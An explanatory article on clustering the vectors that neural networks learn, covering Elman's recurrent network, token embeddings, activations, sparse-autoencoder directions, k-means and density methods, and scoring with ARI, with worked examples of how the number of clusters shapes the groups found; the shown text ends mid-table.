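# Clustering the directions a neural network has learned, and how the number of clusters changes what is found

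## What does it mean to cluster the directions a network has learned?

A neural network works on numbers, so each input, such as a word or an image, must first be turned into a list of numbers called a vector. Training adjusts these vectors, and inputs that need similar treatment tend to end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Clustering methods sort vectors into groups by how close they are to each other, without using labels. Clustering a network's vectors summarizes what the network has learned to treat alike, for example by sorting fifty thousand words into a couple of hundred groups. The analyst mostly controls the number of groups, either by setting it directly or by setting something else that determines it.

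*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) gives a small, much-cited example. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun", using a vocabulary of 29 words, and joined them into one stream of about 27,000 words. Each word entered the network as a string of 31 bits with one bit on. The strings for any two different words are at right angles, so the input put *cat* no closer to *mouse* than to *smash*. Elman trained the network only to predict the next word. It was a simple recurrent network, in which the middle or "hidden" layer receives each new word together with a copy of its own previous state.

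After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the connections, ran the stream through once more and saved the values of the 150 hidden units at every word. He averaged these over all the occurrences of each word, which left 29 vectors, and built a tree by joining the most similar vectors first. Verbs fell on one main branch and nouns on the other. Within the verbs, the tree separated those that always take an object from those that sometimes or never do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animates into humans and animals, and the inanimates into groups that included food and breakable things. Elman had not given the network any of these labels. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a network of the same design, which they credit to Elman, on strings from an artificial grammar and also clustered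 its hidden states.

The averages for two nouns could resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing, because a hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns follow different words than verbs do. Elman reports this problem in a footnote that credits Tony Plate. To check for it, Elman clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual states. No occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch, and the tree appeared to be the same as before, with extra branches at the ends. This passes the test Plate proposed, but it probably doesn't fully resolve the problem. Occurrences of one word share the same input, so even an untrained network might keep them together. Clustering the hidden states before training would be a more direct control.

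In another test, Elman replaced *man* throughout with *zog*, an invented word whose bit pattern was new to the network, and did no further training. *Zog* took the place of *man* in the tree. The network could not have learned anything about *zog* itself, so the word's position must have come from the contexts in which it appeared.

### Three kinds of vector

Elman clustered hidden states. Current work on language models also clusters two other kinds of vector, and a cluster means something different for each of the three.

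A language model has a table with one row for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The row is the token's stored embedding, and it is the same in every context, so *bank* has one row for both its river and money senses. A cluster of rows is a set of tokens that the network represents similarly before it processes any context. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 rows of RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, into 200 clusters and read through all of them. They set aside 74 clusters as uninteresting, including 59 that contained only symbols and word parts. They list 67 whose tokens are related in meaning, such as clusters of time zones, body parts, sports teams and words about smell.

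Meaning only partly determines which words end up in these clusters. Grindrod and Grindrod found two clusters of colours and flavours, one with capitals (*Blue*, *Chocolate*) and one without (*orange*, *chocolate*). Words in the same cluster are also not necessarily synonyms, and opposites often cluster together. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) gives the example of *hot* and *cold*, which both concern temperature.

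Language models also use a table at the output end to score candidates for the next token, and researchers cluster that table too. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) does so to define subject areas from the model's own vocabulary table instead of from human categories. *FlashHead* (2026) does so for speed, sorting the 128,256 tokens of Llama-3.2 into 8,016 clusters of sixteen tokens each. Equal clusters are convenient for a computer, but there is no reason to expect the natural groups in a language to all be the same size.

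The second kind of vector is the activation, the vector at a given layer while the network processes a particular input. Elman's hidden states were activations. Clustering activations groups occurrences of words, so one word can belong to several clusters. In Elman's full tree, occurrences of *boy* at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, and so did occurrences at the end. Averaging over contexts, as in his first tree, erases this distinction. The set of activations, unlike the set of table rows, depends on which text the analyst runs through the network, so a group with no examples in that text cannot appear in the clustering.

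The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that an analyst trains on the activations of the first. As Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes it, an SAE learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. One half, the encoder, reads an activation *a* and puts out a long list of strengths *f*, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by the direction *d* that belongs to it and adds up the results:

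*a* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

where *b* is a constant vector. Training rewards a close match and penalises or caps the number of strengths above zero. An activation for the word *Paris* in a French text might come back as four parts of a "French text" direction plus three parts of a "capital city" direction. The dictionary is large: the SAEs that Rumbelow uses for comparison, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, have 16,384 entries.

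Each *d* is a decoder direction in the same space as the activations, so the same clustering methods apply to it. A cluster of decoder directions is a set of dictionary entries that push the rebuilt activation in similar ways. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) runs k-means on normalised vectors that represent SAE features and warns that the results are "clusters of SAE features, not clusters of examples". Connecting these clusters to texts takes a further step. One scoring rule in the paper gives each prompt the fraction of a cluster's features that fire on it, so a prompt that activates two features in a cluster of eight scores 0.25.

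A prompt can score on many clusters of directions at once. Clustering activations directly instead puts each activation in a single cluster, even when it mixes several things. Rumbelow acknowledges this limit, noting that an activation near regions A and B is not necessarily a sum of A and B.

### Direction, cosine and centring

A vector has a length and a direction. The vectors (3,4) and (6,8) have the same direction, although the second is twice as long. Analysts compare directions by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths.

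cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

For (3,4) and (4,3) this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for two at a right angle, and −1 for two that point in opposite directions.

Ignoring the vectors' lengths is a choice. *FlashHead* justifies it for token embeddings by citing earlier findings that meaning lies mostly in a vector's direction and only a little in its length. For activations, Rumbelow calls ignoring length the field's working assumption and acknowledges that another measure of distance would produce different groups.

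Cosine similarity can hide the differences between vectors that share a large common part. The vectors (1,10) and (−1,10) have a cosine of (−1 + 100) / 101 = 0.98, so they look nearly identical, but only because both contain the same 10. Centring subtracts the shared offset, (0,10), which leaves (1,0) and (−1,0). These point in opposite directions, with cosine −1. Activations in language models have a large common offset, according to Rumbelow, and without centring the cosine between almost any two of them is high.

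The cosine between two activation vectors depends on the centre subtracted from them, so estimating the centre from an unrepresentative sample can change it. Subtracting (0,9) from (1,10) and (−1,10) gives (1,1) and (−1,1), with cosine 0. Subtracting (2,10) gives (−1,0) and (−3,0), with cosine 1. Two clusterings of the same activations can therefore differ because their centres were computed from different text, even if they use the same number of clusters. Rumbelow computes the centre once, from a calibration sample, and keeps it fixed. She averages the directions of the sampled activations and scales the result to match how far the raw activations extend along it. She then subtracts this centre from every vector and rescales each one to length 1.

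### K-means on unit vectors

Once all vectors have length 1, cosine and ordinary distance carry the same information, because the cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance (Schubert, Lang and Feher, 2021, *Accelerating Spherical k-Means*). K-means groups vectors so that squared distances are small, which also favors high cosines. The analyst picks the number of clusters, K, and the algorithm starts with K centroids. It assigns each vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats until no vector changes cluster.

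Suppose there are four directions in a plane, at 0, 20, 90 and 110 degrees, and K = 2. The centroids start in poor positions, at 0 and 20 degrees.

1. Assign. The vector at 0 stays with the first centroid. The other three are all closer to the second, including the one at 90, whose cosine is 0 with the first centroid and 0.34 with the second.
2. Move. The first centroid stays at 0. The second goes to the average of the vectors at 20, 90 and 110, which points to about 75 degrees.
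3. Assign again. The vector at 20 now has cosine 0.94 with the first centroid and 0.57 with the second, so it switches. The vectors at 90 and 110 stay where they are.
4. Move again. The centroids go to 10 and 100 degrees. Another round of assignment changes nothing, and the algorithm stops with {0, 20} and {90, 110}.

The bad start did no harm here, but with many vectors k-means can end with a poor grouping, and different starts can give different answers. A common remedy, k-means++, spreads out the starting points. Schubert and colleagues' version for directions picks the first starting point at random, then picks each later one with a probability proportional to 1 minus its highest cosine with the points already chosen. If the first pick is the vector at 0 degrees, the one at 20 has a 2.5% chance of being picked next, compared with 42% for the one at 90 and 56% for the one at 110.

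The average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they are all identical. Spherical k-means, which Dhillon and Modha's *Concept Decompositions for Large Sparse Text Data using Clustering* studied as a way to sort documents, differs from ordinary k-means only in rescaling each centroid to length 1 after every move. This doesn't change the result in the example above, but *Inverted-File k-Means Clustering* (2020) points out that the two versions do not always agree.

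Suppose one centroid comes from a tight cluster of unit vectors and has length 1, while another comes from two unit vectors 120 degrees apart and has length 0.5. The two centroids point in opposite directions, and a new unit vector lies at 80 degrees to the first and 100 degrees to the second. The new vector is closer in direction to the first centroid, but ordinary distance assigns it to the second (squared distance 1.42, against 1.65) because a short centroid lies nearer the origin. Ordinary k-means thus gives loose clusters an advantage unrelated to direction, and stretching every centroid to length 1 removes it.

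The choice of centre affects the clusters only when the analyst rescales the vectors to length 1. Ordinary k-means on raw vectors gives the same clusters with or without centring, because subtracting the same vector from every vector leaves the distances between them unchanged.

A centroid can be a misleading label for its cluster, because it is an average and may resemble nothing in the cluster. The centroids at 10 and 100 degrees, for example, were not among the four directions. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* ran k-means on token embeddings with 768 entries each and looked for the token nearest to each centroid, hoping it would show what the cluster was about. The search kept returning the same few odd strings, which were rarely even members of the cluster. Grindrod and Grindrod avoided this problem by listing the five members of each cluster closest to its centroid, though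 they say they have not tested the intuition that the words in the middle are the typical ones.

### Methods where another setting fixes the count

K-means returns K clusters whatever the data look like. With K set to two, it splits four evenly spaced directions into two clusters, just as it does the four above. Other methods don't require choosing K, but each has some other setting that controls how many clusters it returns.

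Agglomerative clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. The merges form a tree, and Elman's tree was of this general kind. The analyst gets clusters by cutting the tree at a chosen height, or by stopping the merging at a chosen distance, as in *Unsupervised Key-phrase Extraction and Clustering for Classification Scheme in Scientific Publications* (2021). Of the four directions, those at 0 and 20 degrees merge at a distance of 20 degrees, as do those at 90 and 110. The two pairs then merge at 90 degrees, if the distance between clusters is the average over all pairs of members. A cut between 20 and 90 degrees gives two clusters, a lower cut gives four, a higher cut gives one, and no cut gives three. In Elman's tree, a cut just below the top separates verbs from nouns, and lower cuts give finer groups until only the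 29 single words remain. One tree therefore contains every available clustering, and the clusters from a lower cut lie inside those from a higher one. Clusters from separate k-means runs at different K do not nest in this way.

Density-based clustering looks for crowded regions with emptier space between them. HDBSCAN, the best-known version for this kind of work, estimates the density around each vector from the distance to its near neighbours. It then raises the density required for membership step by step, which breaks the data into pieces. Pieces smaller than a minimum size do not count as clusters. From the rest, HDBSCAN keeps those that survive over a wide range of densities, and it leaves the remaining vectors unassigned, as noise. If a fifth direction at 230 degrees is added to the four above, K-means with K = 2 has to assign it to a cluster, but a density-based method with a minimum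 size of two can return the two pairs and leave the fifth direction unassigned. With a minimum of three, neither pair qualifies. The minimum size and the number of neighbours used to estimate density therefore determine how many clusters come out. Work on image networks also uses density-based methods. For example, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a layer where all the birds sit in one cluster just before the separate breeds emerge.

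Rumbelow's method is simpler than either, because it must process a very long stream of activations in a single pass. The first activation becomes an exemplar. Each later one joins the nearest exemplar if it lies within a distance threshold, and otherwise becomes an exemplar itself. The number of clusters therefore depends on the threshold. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a threshold at the 8th percentile of the distances between sampled activations produced 226 regions, and one at the 0.5th percentile produced 18,674. The clusters also depend on the order in which the activations arrive. With a threshold of 100 degrees, the four directions form {0, 20, 90} and {110} if the vector at 0 comes first, but a single cluster if the vector at 20 does.

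### Scoring a clustering against known groups

Sometimes the right groups are known, because an experimenter built them into the data or people labelled the items. The simplest way to compare a clustering with these ground-truth groups is purity, the fraction of items that belong to the most common ground-truth group in their cluster.

A defect of purity is that splitting a cluster can never lower it. The members of the old cluster's most common group are divided between the two new clusters, and the most common group in each new cluster is at least as large as its share of them. When every item has its own cluster, purity is 1, even though nothing has been grouped. Purity should therefore rise from K = 50 to K = 500 on almost any data, including data with no groups in it.

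The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this by working with pairs. Count the pairs of items that share both a cluster and a ground-truth group. Then compare this number with the number one would expect by chance:

ARI = (observed pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

The expected number is the count of pairs that share a cluster times the count that share a ground-truth group, divided by the count of all pairs. The maximum is the average of the first two counts. A perfect match scores 1, a random grouping scores about 0, and a grouping worse than chance scores below 0.

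Suppose the true groups among the four directions are {0, 20} and {90, 110}. The four directions form six pairs, and in two of those pairs both directions belong to the same true group.

| Clustering | Purity | Observed pairs | Expected | Maximum | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| {0, 20}, {90, 110} | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |
| {0, 20}, {90}, {110} | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
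| Each alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {0, 90}, {20, 110} | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 | −0.5 |

The second, third and fourth rows have the same purity but different ARIs. ARI is lower when a clustering is too fine or too coarse.

ARI is biased towards large groups because it counts pairs of items. A group of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs and a group of 10 contains 45, so a clustering can score close to 1 and still miss every small group in the data. The score also depends on how the analyst handles vectors that a method leaves unassigned. Dropping them before scoring tends to inflate the score because it removes the hard cases, while treating them as one more cluster penalises the method for leaving them unassigned. Two ARI figures for the same HDBSCAN run can differ for this reason alone.

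## Why would a network give similar directions to things it treats alike?

K-means returns K clusters for any data, so the clusters are informative only if training gives similar directions to things that need similar treatment. The simplest reason to expect this is a symmetry in the data.

Suppose English writers chose between *sofa* and *couch* by tossing a coin. The two words would occur in the same contexts, with the same text after them. Let *a* and *b* be their rows in the embedding table, and consider only passages that contain one of the two words, once. If the rest of the network stays fixed, the training loss on these passages (the average prediction error that training reduces) is

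L(*a*, *b*) = ½ *f*(*a*) + ½ *f*(*b*)

The function *f* is the same for *sofa* and *couch*, because only the coin toss distinguishes the passages. Swapping the two rows leaves the loss unchanged. Any row that works best for *sofa* also works best for *couch*, so nothing in the loss pushes the two rows apart.

That alone does not bring the rows together. If *f* has a single lowest point and training reaches it, the rows end up identical, but the loss of a neural network is rarely so simple. For example, if each row has a single entry and *f*(*a*) = (*a*² − 1)², then *f* is lowest at both 1 and −1. If *a* starts at 0.1 and *b* at −0.1, training moves *a* up to 1 and *b* down to −1, so two interchangeable words finish in opposite directions with zero loss. An input row also changes mainly when its token appears in the text, so a rare token's row stays near its random starting vector. Two random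 directions in 768 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine usually within about 0.07 of zero.

In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) made a second copy of each of the 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary and gave each copy its own random starting vector. They replaced each occurrence of a token in the training text with one of its two copies at random, and trained a small language model of GPT-2's design on 1.2 billion tokens. After training, the vectors of the two copies had an average cosine of about 0.8. The cosine was higher for frequent tokens than for rare ones, and higher still in word2vec, a much simpler model that learns word vectors from neighbouring words.

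So the symmetry makes the twins' directions largely similar but not identical, and because of the remaining difference, the model needed about 17% more data to match one trained without twins. It still did much better than a model trained on half the text, even though each copy appeared only half as often as the original token, so what it learned from one copy must have carried over to the other. Schäfer and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on language-understanding tasks using only one copy of each token, and it scored 71% when tested on either copy.

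Merging natural near-duplicates such as *now* and *Now* made the model worse, presumably because the capital letter carries information. Grindrod and Grindrod's results fit this, since they found separate clusters of capitalised and uncapitalised colour words in RoBERTa.

### Similar directions, different treatment

A network can treat two items differently even when their directions are almost the same, because a later layer can enlarge a small difference. Suppose the hidden vectors of two items are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01). Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, and almost any clustering would put them together. If the next layer multiplies the second entry by 100, the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

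In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) show that a linear network's outputs alone don't determine the cosines between its hidden vectors. Their network only multiplies and adds, and it has a single hidden layer. One matrix of weights, W₁, turns an item into a hidden vector, and another, W₂, turns the hidden vector into a list of the item's properties. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. But Q can squeeze or stretch the hidden layer in any direction, which can change the cosines.

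In this model, how much the freedom matters depends on the starting weights. When training starts from small random weights, Q ends up close to a rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small weights, and the similarities between items in their hidden layers were nearly identical. Two networks that started from large weights had different similarities, although both had learned the same outputs. Clustering the second pair could produce different groups for the same behaviour. A cluster in a hidden layer is therefore only indirect evidence that the network treats its members alike, so researchers also test groups by intervening on the network.

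### Why broad groups dominate

Few real words are interchangeable. Most share some of their contexts, and the amount they share often follows a hierarchy. For example, a three-level hierarchy could contain eight items: two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. The similarity might be 0.8 within a pair, 0.5 between a bird and a fish or between a tree and a flower, and 0.1 between an animal and a plant.

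| | Robin | Canary | Salmon | Trout | Oak | Pine | Rose | Daisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Canary | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Salmon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Oak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
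| Rose | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Daisy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of eight numbers, one per item, that the matrix only rescales. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor, and it measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along that pattern. One eigenvector gives +1 to every animal and −1 to every plant. Multiplying robin's row by it gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 2.4. The other animals also get 2.4 and the plants get −2.4, so the eigenvalue is 2.4.

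| What the pattern contrasts | Calculation from robin's row | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all eight have the same sign | 1 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| The two halves: animals and plants | 1 + 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Two pairs in one half, such as birds and fish | 1 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Two items in one pair | 1 − 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

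The largest eigenvalue corresponds to what all eight items share, and centring removes it. The remaining eigenvalues sum to 4.8. Half of that lies along the one direction that separates animals from plants, a third is spread over two directions, and a sixth over four. After centring, the cosine between two items is 0.67 if they are in the same pair, 0.17 if they are in different pairs but are both animals or both plants, and −0.5 if one is an animal and the other a plant. So a clustering into few groups tends to find the animals and the plants.

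This dominance comes partly from the size of the groups. A formula in the supplement to Saxe and colleagues calculates each eigenvalue by multiplying each jump in similarity at or below its level by the size of the group in which the jump occurs, then adding the results. For the contrast between animals and plants, similarity rises by 0.4 on entering a half (four items), by 0.3 on entering a pair (two items) and by 0.2 on reaching the item itself, so the eigenvalue is 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.4. The eigenvalue for the contrast between birds and fish includes only the last two terms, which add up to 0.8. A real group of two words in a vocabulary of fifty thousand is therefore barely noticeable.

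The broad split can have a smaller eigenvalue than the finer splits if items in neighbouring groups have negative similarity. If the similarity between a bird and a fish (and between a tree and a flower) is changed to −0.2 and the similarity between animals and plants to 0, the eigenvalue for the halves falls to 1.4 and the eigenvalue for the pairs rises to 2.2. Saxe and colleagues suggest that such negative similarities might help explain why people name a *bird* more readily than an *animal*.

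Real vocabulary seems to resemble the first case. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in chains such as *owl*, *bird*, *animal*. They measured how often words appear near each other, corrected for how common each word is, and found that this falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet. They then proved that in a regular binary tree, if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading contrasts between branches are ordered from broad to fine. The proof again uses a swap that leaves the matrix unchanged, this time between two sibling branches, such as all the birds and all the fish. They found the predicted order in word2vec vectors for many sampled parts of WordNet, and in the output table of Gemma 2B, a Google language model.

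A cluster of animal words in a language model might therefore show only that animal words tend to appear near one another. Nava and Wyart likewise argue that the geometry needs no special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Their theory also explains why a single direction can be hard to interpret. Any mixture of the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 is an equally valid eigenvector, so a direction computed from real data may separate birds from fish and trees from flowers at once. Clustering avoids this problem as long as it uses both directions, because rotating the axes does not change the distances between items.

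Other symmetries in text produce shapes that contain no clusters. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove that when the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words stay the same under a group of transformations, those transformations determine the form of the learned vectors. For the months, the transformation shifts every month by one place, and the vectors form a circle. K-means with K = 4 would cut that circle into four arcs, which would look like seasons wherever the cuts fell. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that such shapes survive large disturbances to the co-occurrence statistics, because the structure depends on many words together rather than on a few word pairs.

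### Why broad groups come first in training

A network also tends to learn broad groups earlier. In the model of Saxe and colleagues, each item enters as a string with one bit on, like Elman's words, and the network learns to output the item's properties, such as *can fly* or *has petals*. The properties of all the items split into independent patterns of the kind in the table, and each pattern has a strength *s* in the data, called its singular value. The corresponding strength *a* in the network grows during training according to

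τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor *a* on the right comes from having two layers: each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights. While *a* is small it grows slowly, then it climbs quickly and levels off at *s*. Starting from a small value ε, it comes within ε of its final value after a time of about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε). Strong patterns finish first. A network with one layer lacks the factor *a*, takes about τ ln(*s*/ε) for each pattern, and so learns them all at nearly the same time.

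If the eight-item matrix is read as the overlap between the items' lists of properties, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of its eigenvalues. These square roots are 1.55 for the two halves (animals and plants), 0.89 for the pairs and 0.45 for the single items. Ignoring the logarithm, which changes little, the network takes about 1.7 times as long to learn the pairs as the halves, and about 3.5 times as long to learn the single items.

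Partway through training, the network separates animals from plants but gives a robin and a salmon nearly the same hidden vector. In a four-item version of this task, Saxe and colleagues found that the predicted value of *can fly* for a salmon first rises and later falls. While the network separates only animals from plants, the finer divisions in a k-means clustering with K = 4 would mostly reflect noise.

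In the fully trained network, the hidden vectors are spread more evenly across the patterns than the data are. When training starts from small weights, the hidden vectors' squared length along a pattern is proportional to *s*, while the outputs' is proportional to *s*². For the eight items, this gives hidden cosines of about 0.48 within a pair, 0.22 between pairs in the same half and 0.03 across halves. The direction separating animals from plants is still the strongest, but after centring it holds 30% of the total squared length, compared with 50% in the data. The layer the vectors come from can therefore affect how strongly the broad groups dominate a clustering.

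The derivation assumes linear layers, small starting weights, slow training and uncorrelated inputs, and a language model satisfies few of these assumptions. But the derivation reproduces the sequence seen in an earlier simulation with a nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally the individual items.

### Next-token prediction

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) apply the same mathematics to the task on which language models train. They start with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context anywhere in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then centre the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Next, they consider a simplified model in which training can move every context's vector freely.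 When training runs for a very long time, the vectors keep growing but their directions settle, and the strongest patterns in the centred table largely determine those directions.

Two words that follow exactly the same contexts have identical rows in this table, so they end up with the same direction. The conclusion of the symmetry argument therefore holds here whatever the starting values. Frequency also has no effect in the limit, where a word that followed a context once counts as much as one that followed it a thousand times. Schäfer's rare tokens show how far short of that limit real training stops.

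The same order of learning holds if squared error replaces the usual loss, because the equations then match those of Saxe and colleagues. For the usual loss, Zhao and Thrampoulidis rely on experiments. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …". By 20 passes through the data, it predicted an animal or a plant in the right places. Narrower classes, such as organisms that live in water, emerged between 40 and 200 passes.

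They also use the number of patterns to choose the number of clusters. A word has a positive or negative value on each pattern, so *p* patterns can sort words into as many as 2ᵖ groups by sign. In their plant and animal example, the sign on one pattern picks out the animals, the sign on a second narrows these to mammals, and the sign on a third narrows them to cats. They ran k-means with K = 32 on the five strongest patterns from a collection of children's stories, and with K = 64 on the six strongest from Wikipedia text. The resulting clusters included past-tense verbs and proper names in the stories, and numbers and conjunctions in Wikipedia.

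Individual patterns were mostly uninterpretable, and only some of the k-means clusters had a clear meaning. Sorting GPT-2's word vectors by sign also produced recognisable groups. But these are selected examples, with no count of how many groups made sense. The theory also assumes that vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words, but GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries and its vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis list this as one of the remaining gaps.

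### Clusters of a model's responses

If a network can treat nearby vectors differently, one option is to cluster something closer to the treatment itself. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) takes each token *y* in a context *x* and clusters by how each part of a trained network would respond if the data contained slightly more of that continuation, rather than by embeddings or activations.

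They estimate the answer without retraining. Starting from the trained weights, they sample many nearby sets of weights, favouring those with low loss. For each component *C* of the network, such as an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text), they compute a number called a susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here ℓ is the loss on this token, L is the average loss over the data, and φ is the rise in average loss when only the weights of *C* move. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together across the samples. Pythia-14M, a small public model with 14 million weights, has 32 such components, so each occurrence of a token gets a vector of 32 numbers.

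To explain why these vectors should cluster, Gordon and colleagues split the data into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of contexts with a pattern of continuations, much like the patterns in the eight-item example. They illustrate this with three contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either may follow the third. If each follows the third context half the time, the data has two modes. The first weights both continuations equally and has strength 0.71. The second contrasts them and has strength 0.58. The third context has zero weight in the second mode.

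The vector for any occurrence is then a weighted sum over pairs of context pattern α and continuation pattern β:

χ(*x*, *y*) = Σ *s*(α, β) χ(α, β) − χ̄

The weight *s* measures how much that pair of patterns accounts for *y* following *x*, and it depends only on the data. The vector χ(α, β) is the network's response to the pair, and χ̄ is a constant. Two occurrences that share their main reasons therefore get similar vectors. So do two occurrences that differ only in a mode the network hasn't learned, so a cluster can also form because the network misses a distinction. The explanation remains a hypothesis for real text, because computing the modes would require the true probability of every continuation in every context.

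Gordon and colleagues computed the vectors for 780,000 occurrences, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, including code, legal opinions and emails. They linked each vector to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for sets with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's links that lead outside it. The algorithm starts at a random vector, ranks the vectors around it by how often a random walk would visit them, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It rejects sets of fewer than 20 and sets that include nearly everything the walk can reach, removes the vectors it has visited, and starts again elsewhere. Nobody sets the number of clusters, K, but it depends on the number of neighbours, the reach of the walk and the minimum set size.

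The result was 510 clusters. The same token often appears in several clusters, depending on its function. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same function, such as *will*, *must*, *should* and *would* after a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that a single theme fitted more than 90% of the occurrences.

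A control experiment replaced the low-loss samples with random noise around the trained weights. This gave 288 clusters, which averaged 567 occurrences each, compared with 976 for the low-loss samples. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters. So the structure depends on which nearby weights keep the loss low, and random noise recovers less of it.

Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an entry in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the 14M model. An entry counted as a match if its activation on the token ranked in the top tenth of nearby positions in at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's occurrences. Most matching entries were active in under 5% of occurrences from other clusters, so they were fairly specific. However, the search covered 32,768 entries at each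 of three layers, and some clusters consist of a single repeated token. Any entry that responds to that token would match the cluster, even if the two shared nothing subtler. The unmatched clusters are also hard to interpret, because an occurrence belongs to only one cluster but can activate several entries.

Finally, Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters hold together in larger models. They recomputed the vectors for the same occurrences in five Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, and measured the conductance of the original 510 sets. It stayed well below 1 in every model, while random sets scored about 1. But occurrences of one token might stay close together in any model, so sets matched for their tokens would be a harder test than random sets.

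Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer clusters, with 358 for the 31M model and 249 for the largest. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling is harder in bigger models, distances are noisier when vectors have more entries, and responses to more modes blur together. The 1.4-billion-weight model has presumably learned more patterns than the 14M one, so the number of clusters this method finds is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

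## What changes when the number of clusters changes?

The eight animals and plants of the last section have two correct groupings, one into halves and one into pairs. K-means can return either, depending on K. It looks for the clusters with the lowest cost, which is the sum of the squared distances from each vector to the centroid of its cluster. When all the vectors have length 1, a cluster of *n* items costs

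*n* − (sum of all cosines within the cluster) / *n*

where the sum includes each item's cosine of 1 with itself. Each animal's cosines with the four animals add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.8, so the animals cost 4 − (4 × 2.8) / 4 = 1.2. The plants cost the same. A single pair, such as the two birds, costs 2 − (2 × 1.8) / 2 = 0.2.

| K | Best clusters | Cost | ARI against halves | ARI against pairs |
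|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight together | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Animals, plants | 2.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | One half whole, the other as two pairs | 1.6 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 4 | Four pairs | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 5 | Three pairs, two single items | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
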